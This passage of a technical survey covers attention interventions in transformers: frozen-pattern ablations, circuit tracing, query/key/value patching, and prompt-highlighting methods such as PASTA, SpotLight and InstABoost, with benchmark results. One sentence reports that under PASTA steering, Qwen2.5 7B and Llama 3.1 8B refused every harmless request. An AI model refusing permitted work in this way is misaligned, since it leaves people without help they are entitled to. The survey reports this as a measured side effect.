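The classifiers' robustness to shuffled attention weights carries over less well to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, the encoder had already mixed information across words before the weights were shuffled. In a transformer, attention itself does this mixing, so shuffling the weights in early layers would disrupt it. A language model also has to get a whole distribution over its vocabulary right. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that random shuffling had a larger effect on questions about news articles, the most open-ended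 task in the original experiments.

The objection about detached weights applies fully to transformers. Overwriting an attention pattern shows how the rest of the model responds to it, but doesn't show that the model's queries and keys could produce it.

### Freezing patterns while removing a head

Freezing avoids part of this problem by using weights that the model produced on the same input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used it to study induction heads. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. In small models, this requires an earlier "previous-token head", which copies information about A into the vector at B. The induction head then uses that information in its keys to find B.

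To measure how much a head contributes, the researchers used a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs:

1. Run the unedited model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved patterns.

A full ablation also sets the head's output to zero but lets later heads compute new patterns. Let $\delta_j$ be the change that removing the head causes in the vector at position $j$, and let $A'$ be the pattern that a later head would then compute. Ignoring normalization, the later head's output changes by

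$$\Delta h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \delta_j \;+\; \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_O W_V\, (x_j + \delta_j)$$

The first sum is the effect through values, and the second is the effect through queries and keys. Freezing makes the second sum zero.

Suppose a later head attends to two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 2 and 0. An earlier head supplied 0.5 of the first value and is also the only reason the first position gets more attention than the second.

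| Edit | Later head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | |
| Remove the earlier head, freeze the pattern | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | −0.45 |
| Remove the earlier head, recompute the pattern | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | −1.05 |
| Keep the old values, use the recomputed pattern | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | −0.8 |

The pattern-preserving ablation captures less than half of the full effect. The effects through values (−0.45) and routing (−0.8) sum to −1.25, which is 0.2 larger in magnitude than the total. The difference arises because the two effects interact. Once the later head attends less to the first position, the loss of content there matters less. The shares of the total attributed to content and routing therefore depend on which one the researcher changes first.

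A previous-token head is an extreme case because its main role is to make the induction head attend to the right position. With frozen patterns, the induction head attends there anyway, so a pattern-preserving ablation can make the previous-token head look unimportant even if induction fails without it.

This doesn't undermine the main result of Olsson and colleagues, which concerns the induction heads themselves. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of this improvement seemed to come from induction heads. Those heads are in the last layer, so there are no later patterns to freeze, and both kinds of ablation must give the same result. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of the induction heads are in the second-to-last layer, so the choice of ablation could make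 some difference.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from both methods. We would expect this if the heads studied act mostly through values or have few heads after them, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison for other heads.

Freezing also makes ablation exact in models without MLPs. With frozen patterns, the output scores are a sum of separate terms, apart from normalization, and a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts exactly the terms that contain the chosen head. This no longer holds in models with MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong. Removing a head may shift the input of an MLP and disrupt its neurons even if the head had no meaningful role there, or an MLP may rely on two heads but work reasonably well with only one of them.

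### Counting paths with frozen patterns

The method comes from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, who edited all heads at once to find out whether chains of heads matter. They saved the attention patterns from a normal run and forced the model to use them in every later run. In the next run, they recorded each head's output but added zero to the residual stream in its place. The prediction then depended only on the current token, and the recorded outputs showed what each head would write if it read only the starting vectors.

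The next run adds these recorded outputs to the stream, so the prediction includes the effect of single heads but not of one head reading another's output. During this run, the researcher also records new head outputs, which do include one step of such reading, and uses them in the following run. Each run therefore includes chains of heads one step longer than the last, and the drop in loss between runs measures what those longer chains contribute.

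In a two-layer model without MLPs, chains of two heads contributed little, while single heads in the second layer contributed a lot. This result covers only chains in which the second head reads the first head's output through its values. The induction heads also depended on a first-layer head through their keys, and freezing the attention patterns preserved that dependence. The experiment therefore supports ignoring the value-based chains in this model, but not the first-layer head.

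### Frozen patterns in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, froze attention patterns to make a model's computation on one prompt simple enough to draw as a graph. They worked with an 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced the MLPs with a large set of features, units that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then held the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run.

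With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. It equals the first feature's activation times a constant weight, and the incoming effects add up to the receiving feature's input. If attention could change, this sum would not be well defined, because each feature's effect would depend on how the others had changed the attention. After the researchers add a correction for the features' errors, the simplified model exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt. It may still respond differently from the original model when its inputs change, so they test the graphs by perturbing features in the original model.

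The graphs show what information moves between positions, but not why a head attends where it does. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each letter to its word, but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

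This omission can remove the most interesting part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that this happens because the last position reads from "Sally", but it doesn't show why that position reads from "Sally" and not another word.

### Explaining the attention logits

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by decomposing the attention logits. They write the vector at each position as a sum of features, $x_i \approx \sum_f a_f u_f$, where $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ and $u_f$ is its direction. The logit is then a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position:

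$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, a_g\; u_f^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_g$$

The sum is exact in a standard attention layer if it includes a bias and the reconstruction error. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys need a modified formula. A large term means a particular feature of the reading token matches a particular feature of the token it reads.

The researchers also had to identify which heads carry each connection in the graph. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers therefore describe the residual stream in terms of features at every layer, which leaves only one attention step between neighboring layers. The drawback is that effects through MLPs are no longer linear.

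In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combine two rules: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads use to compute their keys at "Sally". The values stayed the same, so the edit changed where the heads attended but not what they could copy from "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead suggested generic names for aunts.

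They had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to do this. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it and compensate. An edit can therefore have a much larger effect when the other patterns are frozen than when they can change in response. The frozen result is more relevant to what particular heads contribute, and the unfrozen result to what the whole model will do.

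The decomposition also explains how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Heads at the answer position match a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option. Weakening this feature in the keys of the right option and adding it to the keys of a wrong one changed the model's choice.

The method is limited because the sum explains one logit, while an attention weight depends on all of them. A logit of 5 gives a token almost all the attention if the other logits are near zero, but only about half if another token also has a logit of 5. Explaining why a head attends to one token may therefore require explaining why it ignores the others. The method provides the numbers for all positions, but Kamath and colleagues still look by hand for the effects that inhibit attention to the other tokens.

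### Patching queries, keys, values and patterns

Patching replaces part of an attention head's computation with the same part computed on another input. Because attention has several parts, the researcher can choose how much of the routing to copy.

| Replaced quantity | Routing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Query at one position | Changes for that position's whole row | Stays |
| Key at one position | Changes wherever other tokens consider reading that position | Stays |
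| Value at one position | Stays | Changes for every token that reads it |
| Key and value at one position | Changes as with a key | Changes as with a value |
| Whole pattern | Comes entirely from the other input | Stays |

A key patch is a milder edit than a pattern patch. The model still compares the new key with the current prompt's queries, and the softmax still normalizes the resulting score with those of the other positions. In the earlier example, a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a sink, a target and another token. If a key from another prompt multiplies the target's unnormalized weight by four, the target's share rises from 0.3 to 0.63, and the other shares shrink in proportion. A pattern patch would instead replace all three weights with those from the other prompt, regardless of the current query.

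Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a rotated key patched from position 12 into position 20 has the wrong angle. To avoid this, the researcher has to match the positions or patch the key before the rotation. In models with grouped-query attention, several heads share each key, so patching one changes the routing of every head in the group.

The best-known use of query patching is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers traced this behavior to 26 heads. At the last position, "name mover" heads attend to Mary's name and copy it. Some earlier heads detect that John's name has appeared twice, and others, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer the name movers away from his name.

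To test this link, the researchers replaced only the part of the name movers' queries that comes from the S-inhibition heads, using values from a prompt with different names and no repetition. The name movers then attended less to "Mary" and more to "John". Since the edit didn't change the name movers' keys or values, this shows that the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. Replacing the whole output of the S-inhibition heads would also have changed everything else that depends on it. The name movers' importance is harder to estimate because backup heads become active when researchers remove them.

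Patching a head's attention pattern and values separately can also show whether two prompts differ in routing or in content. If patching in the other prompt's pattern changes the answer but patching in its values doesn't, the prompts differ mainly in where the head reads. If only patching both changes the answer, the pattern and values have to come from the same prompt, because either patch alone combines locations from one prompt with content from the other.

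### Uniform, average and idealized patterns

Some experiments replace a head's attention pattern with one that doesn't come from any particular input. Uniform attention, for example, gives every available token the same weight, so the head still passes on the average of their value vectors but no longer selects among them. With a causal mask, the tenth token attends to each of the first ten tokens with a weight of 0.1.

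Experiments with uniform attention measure different things depending on whether the model trains with it or receives it afterward. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested classifiers trained with uniform weights, so the scores show how well the task can be done without selective attention. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* replaces learned attention with uniform attention in trained models, which measures how much those models depend on the patterns they learned.

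Uniform attention can also make a head more active instead of switching it off. With values of 0 for a sink, 2 for a target and 1 for another token, the head in the earlier example outputs 0.7 normally and 1.0 under uniform attention, because it normally puts most of its attention on the sink. In a language model where many heads attend mostly to the first token, uniform attention could do harm by adding unwanted content as well as by removing useful selection.

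An average pattern avoids this because it keeps the head's usual preference for the first token or for nearby ones and removes only what varies between inputs. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), Li, Tai and colleagues selected the heads whose patterns varied least and replaced their attention weights with fitted averages halfway through training. The averages depend only on a token's absolute position and its distance from the reading token. Replacing 25% of the heads in a model with 124 million parameters raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.77%. After further training on a task of recalling paired items, this model handled larger numbers of pairs better than one with ordinary attention.

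This suggests that a quarter of the heads can do without routing that depends on the input. But the model had the second half of training to adapt, and the same replacement in a finished model might harm performance more. The result also doesn't show that these heads were unimportant, since a head that always reads the previous token can be essential.

A researcher can also write down the pattern that a head should have if a hypothesis about it is correct. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's researchers used two-layer models without MLPs and compared three losses: the normal one, the loss with the head removed, and the loss with the idealized pattern. The share that the idealized pattern recovers is

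$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealized}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

For a previous-token head, a pattern that always attends to the preceding token recovered 99%. For an induction head, a pattern that attends to the first token and to the token after an earlier copy of the current one recovered about 65%. The pattern needs the first token because the idealized head would otherwise have nothing to attend to when the text contains no repetition. Also matching pairs of preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. The usual description of the previous-token head is thus almost complete for predicting loss in these models, but the description of the induction head leaves out the source of about a quarter of its contribution.

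### Swapping attention maps between images

In image generation, researchers transfer attention patterns to keep part of a picture while changing the rest. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, cross-attention passes information from the words of the prompt to positions in the image. The queries come from the image, and the keys and values come from the text. The weights for one word form a map of where that word influences the image.

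Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, used these maps to edit generated images. Changing one word of a prompt normally changes the whole composition, even with the same starting noise. To preserve the composition, they saved the maps while generating the first image and substituted them for the new maps when generating the second image from the new prompt. The values came from the new words, so the new object appeared with the layout of the old one.

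The method handles three kinds of edit. To replace a word, it gives the new word the old word's map. To add words, it transfers the maps only for the words that both prompts share. To strengthen or weaken a word, it multiplies that word's map by a factor. It doesn't renormalize afterward, so this last edit has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying the word's value vector by the same factor.

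Reusing the old attention maps at every step can be too restrictive if the new object has a different shape. Hertz and colleagues therefore transfer the maps only during the initial steps, when the composition forms, and let the model compute its own maps afterward.

*MasaCtrl* (2023), by Cao, Wang and colleagues, makes nearly the opposite edit. In self-attention, where image positions attend to each other, it takes the queries from the new image and the keys and values from the original. The model computes a new attention pattern but can only copy content from the original, so an animal can change its pose and keep its appearance. Together, the two methods show that attention patterns largely control layout in these models, while values largely control appearance. A successful edit shows that the patterns can control layout, but other parts of the model may also contribute to it in normal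 use.

### Steering without moving attention

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream. The vector is usually meant to add some content, such as a more formal tone, but it also enters the keys of later heads and can redirect their attention. Freezing the attention patterns would prevent this redirection in a single pass over a fixed text. Freezing is less suitable for generating text, because the steered model soon writes different words from the unsteered one, and the patterns recorded from the unsteered model no longer match the text.

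*Key-Orthogonal Projections* (2026) instead constrains the steering so that attention stays intact. The attention formula shows what such a constraint involves. If $\delta$ is added at key position $j$, and normalization is ignored, the attention logit changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot W_K \delta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This is zero whenever $W_K\delta$ is orthogonal to the query. A researcher can therefore collect the queries that typically attend to the position and remove any component of $\delta$ that would change their logits. A stricter version keeps only the part of $\delta$ in the null space of $W_K$, which leaves the logits unchanged for every possible query.

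The strict version quickly uses up the dimensions available for steering. In Llama 3 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each layer has eight sets of keys with 128 dimensions each. The keys of one layer can therefore respond to at most 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream, which leaves at least 3,072 for steering. But if the keys of four layers responded to entirely different dimensions, none would be left. Protecting many layers is feasible only if their keys respond to overlapping dimensions or if the constraint covers just the queries that occur in practice.

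Even then, attention can change in other ways. Steering a position also changes its own queries, which the constraint on keys doesn't cover. Most models rescale each vector before computing keys, so adding $\delta$ slightly shrinks everything else at that position. MLPs can also turn a vector that initially has no effect on keys into one that changes them in later layers. Researchers should therefore check whether the constraint worked by comparing attention patterns on the same text with and without steering.

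## Scaling attention toward marked text in chosen heads

Attention steering is commonly used to emphasize part of a prompt. A user marks the text, such as an instruction, and the software makes some heads attend to it more. The first widely used method for this was PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach), which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*.

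### The formula

Let $G$ be the set of marked tokens. In each steered head, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked tokens by a small factor $\alpha$ and renormalizes the row:

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & j \in G \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & j \notin G \end{cases}, \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in G} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} A_{ij}$$

The standard value of $\alpha$ is 0.01. Because of the renormalization, this is equivalent to multiplying the marked weights by 100, or adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to their attention logits. If the marked span has a total weight of 0.3, its new weight is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7), or about 0.98. A span that starts with a weight of 0.01 ends up with about half of the head's attention.

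The head in the earlier example had weights of 0.6 on a sink, 0.3 on a target and 0.1 on another token. Marking the target raises the head's output from 0.7 to 1.96. Most of the added weight comes from the sink, so a head that was mostly idle now copies nearly the full value of the marked text.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues preferred multiplying the marked tokens' weights because this keeps them in proportion to one another, whereas adding a large constant to each would spread attention almost evenly over the span. They advise against setting $\alpha$ to zero, since the steered heads would then give no attention to the rest of the prompt. Taken literally, the formula also scales down attention to tokens the model has already generated. This may be one reason why several published outputs repeat the same answer, although a model without instruction tuning might do that anyway.

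### The search for heads

PASTA steers only some heads, which it finds by trial:

1. Take about 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks.
2. Steer one head at a time and measure the model's performance on each task.
3. Rank all the heads separately for each task.
4. Keep the heads that are among the top $k$ on every task.

The following table shows how many heads the search found with four tasks. The last column is the expected overlap if the four rankings were independent, which is $N(k/N)^4$ for a model with $N$ heads.

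| Model | $k$ | Heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (1,024 heads) | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| | 400 | 53 | 24 |
| | 500 | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J (448 heads) | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| | 275 | 72 | 64 |
| | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| | 350 | 153 | 167 |

Some heads in LLaMA-7B seem useful to steer across tasks. In GPT-J, the overlap between tasks is close to chance, and a head could qualify for the largest set by ranking above the bottom 98 on every task. The researchers used validation data to choose among these sets, and the choice varied by task. They steered 53 or 86 heads in LLaMA-7B and between 52 and 153 in GPT-J, or up to about a third of the model's heads.

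Steering every head in LLaMA-7B made it worse at producing JSON than steering none. The effect of steering a single head or layer varied widely. Steering more heads made the model follow the marked instruction more often, but past some point its answers became less accurate and its text more repetitive. Zhang, Singh and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis makes the model neglect other information it needs, and they recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

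### Results on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J

Two of the four tasks test whether the model follows an instruction at the end of a short biography. In one, the instruction is to give the person's occupation as JSON. In the other, it is to rewrite the text with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The instruction is the marked span in both. In the third task, the model names the occupation, and the marked span is the first sentence, which states it. The fourth uses CounterFact prompts that give an old fact and then a new one, such as that Kevin Garnett, a basketball player, is now a baseball player. The new fact is marked, and the model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball".

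| Average score over the four tasks | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples | 67.29 | 44.96 |
| Asterisks around the span | 49.38 | 40.63 |
| Quotation marks around the span | 42.15 | 33.87 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 73.45 | 59.65 |
| PASTA, test task left out of the head search | 85.89 | 77.80 |
| PASTA, test task included | 95.46 | 85.22 |

The row that leaves out the test task is the fairer comparison with prompting, because a user with a new task usually has no labeled examples for choosing heads. PASTA still clearly outperformed prompting in that row. Asterisks hurt LLaMA-7B mainly when they surrounded an instruction, cutting valid JSON from 60.00% to 18.55%. They helped slightly when they surrounded the first sentence of a biography, raising accuracy from 87.36% to 90.62%.

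PASTA can have a serious side effect that the averages don't show. It raised GPT-J's share of valid JSON from 28.83% to 91.50%, but the share of prompts that produced valid JSON with the correct occupation fell from 25.09% to 18.63%. Among valid outputs, the share with the correct occupation fell from about 87% to about 20%. The effect was milder for LLaMA-7B when the JSON task was left out of the search. Valid JSON rose from 60.00% to 88.16%, while correct answers fell from 54.94% to 49.08%.

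A likely reason is that the marked instruction doesn't contain the occupation the model has to give. The steered heads attend to the instruction at the expense of the biography, which does contain it. In the CounterFact task, the marked span contains the answer, and PASTA scored about 99% on both models. The choice of heads also matters. Steering the heads that ranked highest on the JSON task alone led GPT-J to produce 85.71% valid JSON with 79.39% correct answers.

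The pronoun scores are less reliable than the others. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers pointed out in the PASTA paper's public peer review that an empty output scores high because it has no pronouns to change. When the search excluded the pronoun task, PASTA raised GPT-J's score from 39.88% to 91.62%. But a measure of text variety fell from 5.91 to 3.00, the cutoff below which the researchers discarded results, so some of the improvement may come from degraded text.

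### Typographic marks in reading comprehension

The poor results for asterisks and quotation marks in 2023 don't apply to typographic marking in general. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, compared PASTA with four kinds of marks on three reading-comprehension datasets, using two GPT-2 models, GPT-J and Llama 2. They marked the question, the passage or both, and tried both orders of question and passage.

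Average accuracy was 43.17% without emphasis, 43.66% with asterisks, 48.68% with tags containing the word "emphasize", and 49.39% with PASTA. PASTA had the best average but gave the highest accuracy in only 6 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and order. It did best on the GPT-2 models, while quotation marks or tags did better on GPT-J and Llama 2. PASTA can't emphasize the question and passage together when they make up the whole prompt, so its average may cover an easier or harder set of cases than the averages for the marks.

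Asterisks, one of the two marks in the original comparison, were the weakest of the four. The order of the prompt mattered more than any kind of emphasis. Putting the passage before the question raised the average from 36.44% to 49.90% with no emphasis.

Typographic marks don't appear to work by increasing average attention to the marked text. In GPT-2 Large, replacing asterisks around the question with quotation marks raised accuracy from 22.1% to 29.7%, but the average attention weight on the question stayed at 0.0078. Attention could still have changed in a few heads, since this average covers all of them.

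### PASTA on newer models

LLaMA-7B and GPT-J often failed to follow simple instructions, which left a lot of room for improvement. Li, Niu and colleagues dropped the JSON task from their tests because current models get nearly all of it right. They also replaced the pronoun score with one that multiplies the share of converted pronouns by the share of other words preserved, so an empty output scores zero. The table shows their results, in order, for a plain prompt, double asterisks and PASTA with its original head search.

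| Model | CounterFact | Occupation | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0, 57.7, 97.2 | 79.8, 82.9, 87.8 | 93.1, 95.8, 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0, 56.2, 92.7 | 76.1, 80.6, 81.0 | 98.0, 98.1, 82.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6, 45.5, 76.8 | 85.2, 90.9, 88.5 | 98.4, 98.9, 91.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0, 57.6, 74.3 | 89.9, 91.0, 78.0 | 41.3, 38.9, 16.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3, 48.7, 62.7 | 91.3, 92.9, 76.2 | 93.9, 95.8, 68.5 |

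PASTA raised every model's CounterFact score and lowered every model's pronoun score. This fits the explanation above, since the marked span contains the answer in CounterFact, while the pronoun task requires the model to reproduce a biography outside the span. The explanation doesn't account for the Gemma models' lower scores on occupations, where the marked sentence also contains the answer. Marking text with double asterisks had smaller effects but rarely lowered scores.

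PASTA gained little on broader tests of instruction following. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. With PASTA, the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction changed by between −3 and +3 percentage points. In another test, the marked instructions were to refuse harmful requests and answer all others. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

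The side effect seen in GPT-J recurs in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) gave the model grade-school math problems with a required output format. PASTA raised compliance with the format from 79.2% to 99.2% but lowered correct answers from 82.7% to 48.1%. They then tuned $\alpha$ on IFEval and chose 0.1, which would raise a span's weight from 0.3 to 0.81 instead of 0.98. Correct answers recovered only to 62.7%. Averaged over all their benchmarks, tuned PASTA scored 71.0, slightly below asterisks (71.4) and just above a plain prompt (70.0). But asterisks lowered the IFEval scores of three Qwen2.5 models, so they weren't a dependable alternative.

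These three papers use PASTA as a baseline for new methods, so there was little incentive to tune it well. Still, the results for harmless requests and math problems are so poor that weak tuning isn't the obvious explanation. The original paper found that performance was not sensitive to $\alpha$, but *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for steering, reports that steering Qwen2.5-1.5B beyond a moderate strength reduced both the quality of responses and how well they followed instructions.

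### When the model chooses the span

PASTA needs someone to mark the important text, which is impractical for long documents. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) automates this step with a method called AutoPASTA. The model first reads a question and a passage and writes out the sentence that best supports an answer. A small text encoder then finds the closest matching sentence in the passage, in case the model misquoted it. Finally, the model answers the question from the original prompt while PASTA steers attention to the matched sentence. For questions that combine several facts, AutoPASTA selects a sentence for each fact.

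A shorter head search steers each whole layer first, then tests single heads only in the best layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing heads in six layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 trials in total, compared with 1,024 for the full search. On one dataset, steering the heads it found gave exactly right answers 15.41% of the time, compared with 14.81% for heads from the full search.

AutoPASTA improved question answering, but choosing the right sentences accounts for only a small part of the gain. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer 42.58% of the time with a plain prompt. Repeating the selected sentences in the prompt left accuracy about the same, at 42.10%, while steering attention to them raised it to 58.08%. Steering attention to the entire passage achieved about four-fifths of that improvement (54.88%) without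 selecting any sentences.

Most of the benefit therefore came from moving attention away from everything outside the passage, including the question, the instructions and probably an attention sink at the start. Some of it may also come from shorter answers, since heads that read mostly from the passage may make the model more likely to copy a short phrase. Exact-match scoring counts a correct answer as wrong if the model puts it in a full sentence. Accepting any output that contains the right answer would help distinguish better reading from shorter answers.

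### What the search reveals about the heads

A head passes PASTA's search if shifting its attention toward the marked text improves the output. This is evidence that the head can be used for steering, but it doesn't show that the head normally attends to instructions or that the model needs the head to follow them. A head that normally puts most of its attention on a sink token can work very well for steering, because that attention can be redirected and the head's output matrix happens to pass on useful information from the marked text.

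The search can also miss heads that the model relies on. If a head already gives the instruction nearly all of its attention, scaling barely changes it, so the search would rank that head as having no effect even if the model couldn't follow the instruction without it.

*Failure by Interference* (2025) found a related mismatch in a different kind of steering, used to correct errors in closing parentheses. In several models, the heads that helped most when steered overlapped little with those a separate analysis identified as important for the task. Steering five of these task-relevant heads in one model reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

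The search does not identify a single best set of heads, even for steering. For Qwen3-4B, Li, Niu and colleagues also chose heads by how strongly they reacted when a question became relevant to the text. Steering these heads gave a pronoun score of 95.8 instead of 47.2 but lowered the CounterFact score from 97.2 to 82.6. In the AutoPASTA experiments, Llama 3 8B did better on one dataset with heads selected on HotpotQA than with heads selected on that dataset (41.21% exact matches compared with 33.51%). One reason may be that the search scores heads one at a time, while PASTA steers dozens together, and their combined effect need not equal the sum of their individual effects.

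The rankings reflect something stable about the model. Zhang, Singh and colleagues got nearly the same JSON results when they searched with 200 examples instead of 1,000. They also used the heads found in LLaMA-7B to steer Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. Steering the heads selected for the JSON task raised Vicuna's correct answers from 61.78% to 86.53%, while steering the heads shared by all four tasks lowered them to 56.00%. So a head's response to steering can persist through further training. To learn whether the model uses these heads to follow instructions, a researcher would have to block their edges to the instruction in an unsteered run and compare the damage with that from doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

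## Steering attention in all heads and through the keys

PASTA's search for heads is slow, taking Li and colleagues about two hours for the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the previous section, and the heads it finds for one task may not suit another. Later methods skip the search. SpotLight and InstABoost add a bias to the attention logits in every head, while SEKA and Directer change the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes attention. The main risk with these methods is over-steering, where the model follows the marked instruction more closely but does the rest of its task worse.

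### SpotLight: a minimum share of attention

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor introduced in 2025, only acts when a head gives the marked text too little attention. Let $m$ be the share of a query position's attention that falls on the marked text, and let $\tau$ be a target share. If $m < \tau$, SpotLight adds

$$b = \log\frac{\tau}{m}$$

to the attention logit of every marked token. It does this separately for each query position, in all heads and layers.

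The new share falls short of the target. The bias multiplies the marked tokens' weight by $\tau/m$, which brings it to $\tau$, but the other weights still add up to $1-m$. Renormalization then gives

$$m' = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - m}$$

With a target of 0.30, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.30/1.20, or 0.25. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share always lies between $\tau/(1+\tau)$ and $\tau$, which is 0.23 to 0.30 in this case. To hit the target exactly, the marked weights need a factor $c$ that satisfies $cm/(1-m+cm) = \tau$. Solving for $c$ and taking the logarithm gives

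$$b_{\text{exact}} = \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \log\frac{m}{1-m}$$

In the example, the exact bias is 1.35, while SpotLight adds 1.10.

The shortfall may explain one of the paper's results. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with a version that rescales the attention weights after the softmax to match the target. That version did much worse as the target rose, which they attribute to abrupt changes in the attention distribution. But scaling weights and renormalizing is equivalent to adding a bias before the softmax, so if the rescaling kept the marked tokens' weights in proportion to each other, the two versions differed only in strength. If the marked tokens start with a 0.10 share of the attention and the target is 0.40, the rescaled version gives them 0.40 and SpotLight gives them 0.31.

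Steering every head with PASTA hurt LLaMA-7B, but Venkateswaran and Contractor found that SpotLight worked best in Llama 3.1 8B when it steered all heads in all layers. Steering only one layer, or one head in one layer, often did worse than no steering. Steering strength is a likely reason for the difference, since PASTA's standard setting raises an attention share from 0.10 to 0.92.

On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, seven models followed every instruction in a prompt more often with SpotLight, by 5–11 percentage points. For prompts with ten instructions, the rate rose from 10–21% to 13–28%. On a benchmark of more complex tasks, SpotLight helped most with structure, such as templates and punctuation, but didn't make responses more helpful.

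### InstABoost: a constant boost

*Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which multiplies the attention weights on an instruction at the start of the prompt by a constant $M$ and renormalizes. This is equivalent to adding a bias of $\log M$ to the instruction's attention logits. Like SpotLight, InstABoost applies to all heads, but it distributes the extra attention very differently.

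| Original share | SpotLight, target 0.3 | InstABoost, $M = 10$ | PASTA, standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.231 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.092 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.526 | 0.917 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.811 | 0.977 |

SpotLight makes the largest changes to heads that attend least to the instruction, including heads that normally attend to an attention sink or to the user's question. InstABoost barely changes those heads and increases attention to the instruction in heads that already attend to it.

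The theoretical argument for InstABoost treats a prompt as a set of if-then rules. It builds on Logicbreaks, a framework in which a simplified transformer applies rules by attending to those whose conditions hold and adding up their conclusions. Suppose that $r$ rules from the instruction apply, along with $n$ competing rules from the rest of the context. In the simplified model, all applicable rules have the same attention logit and all others have a much lower one. After boosting, the instruction's share is approximately

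$$\frac{rM}{rM + n}$$

With one instruction rule and nine competing ones, $M = 10$ raises the instruction's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.53. The competing rules include the facts the model has derived so far, so $n$ grows with every step, and the instruction's share shrinks without a boost.

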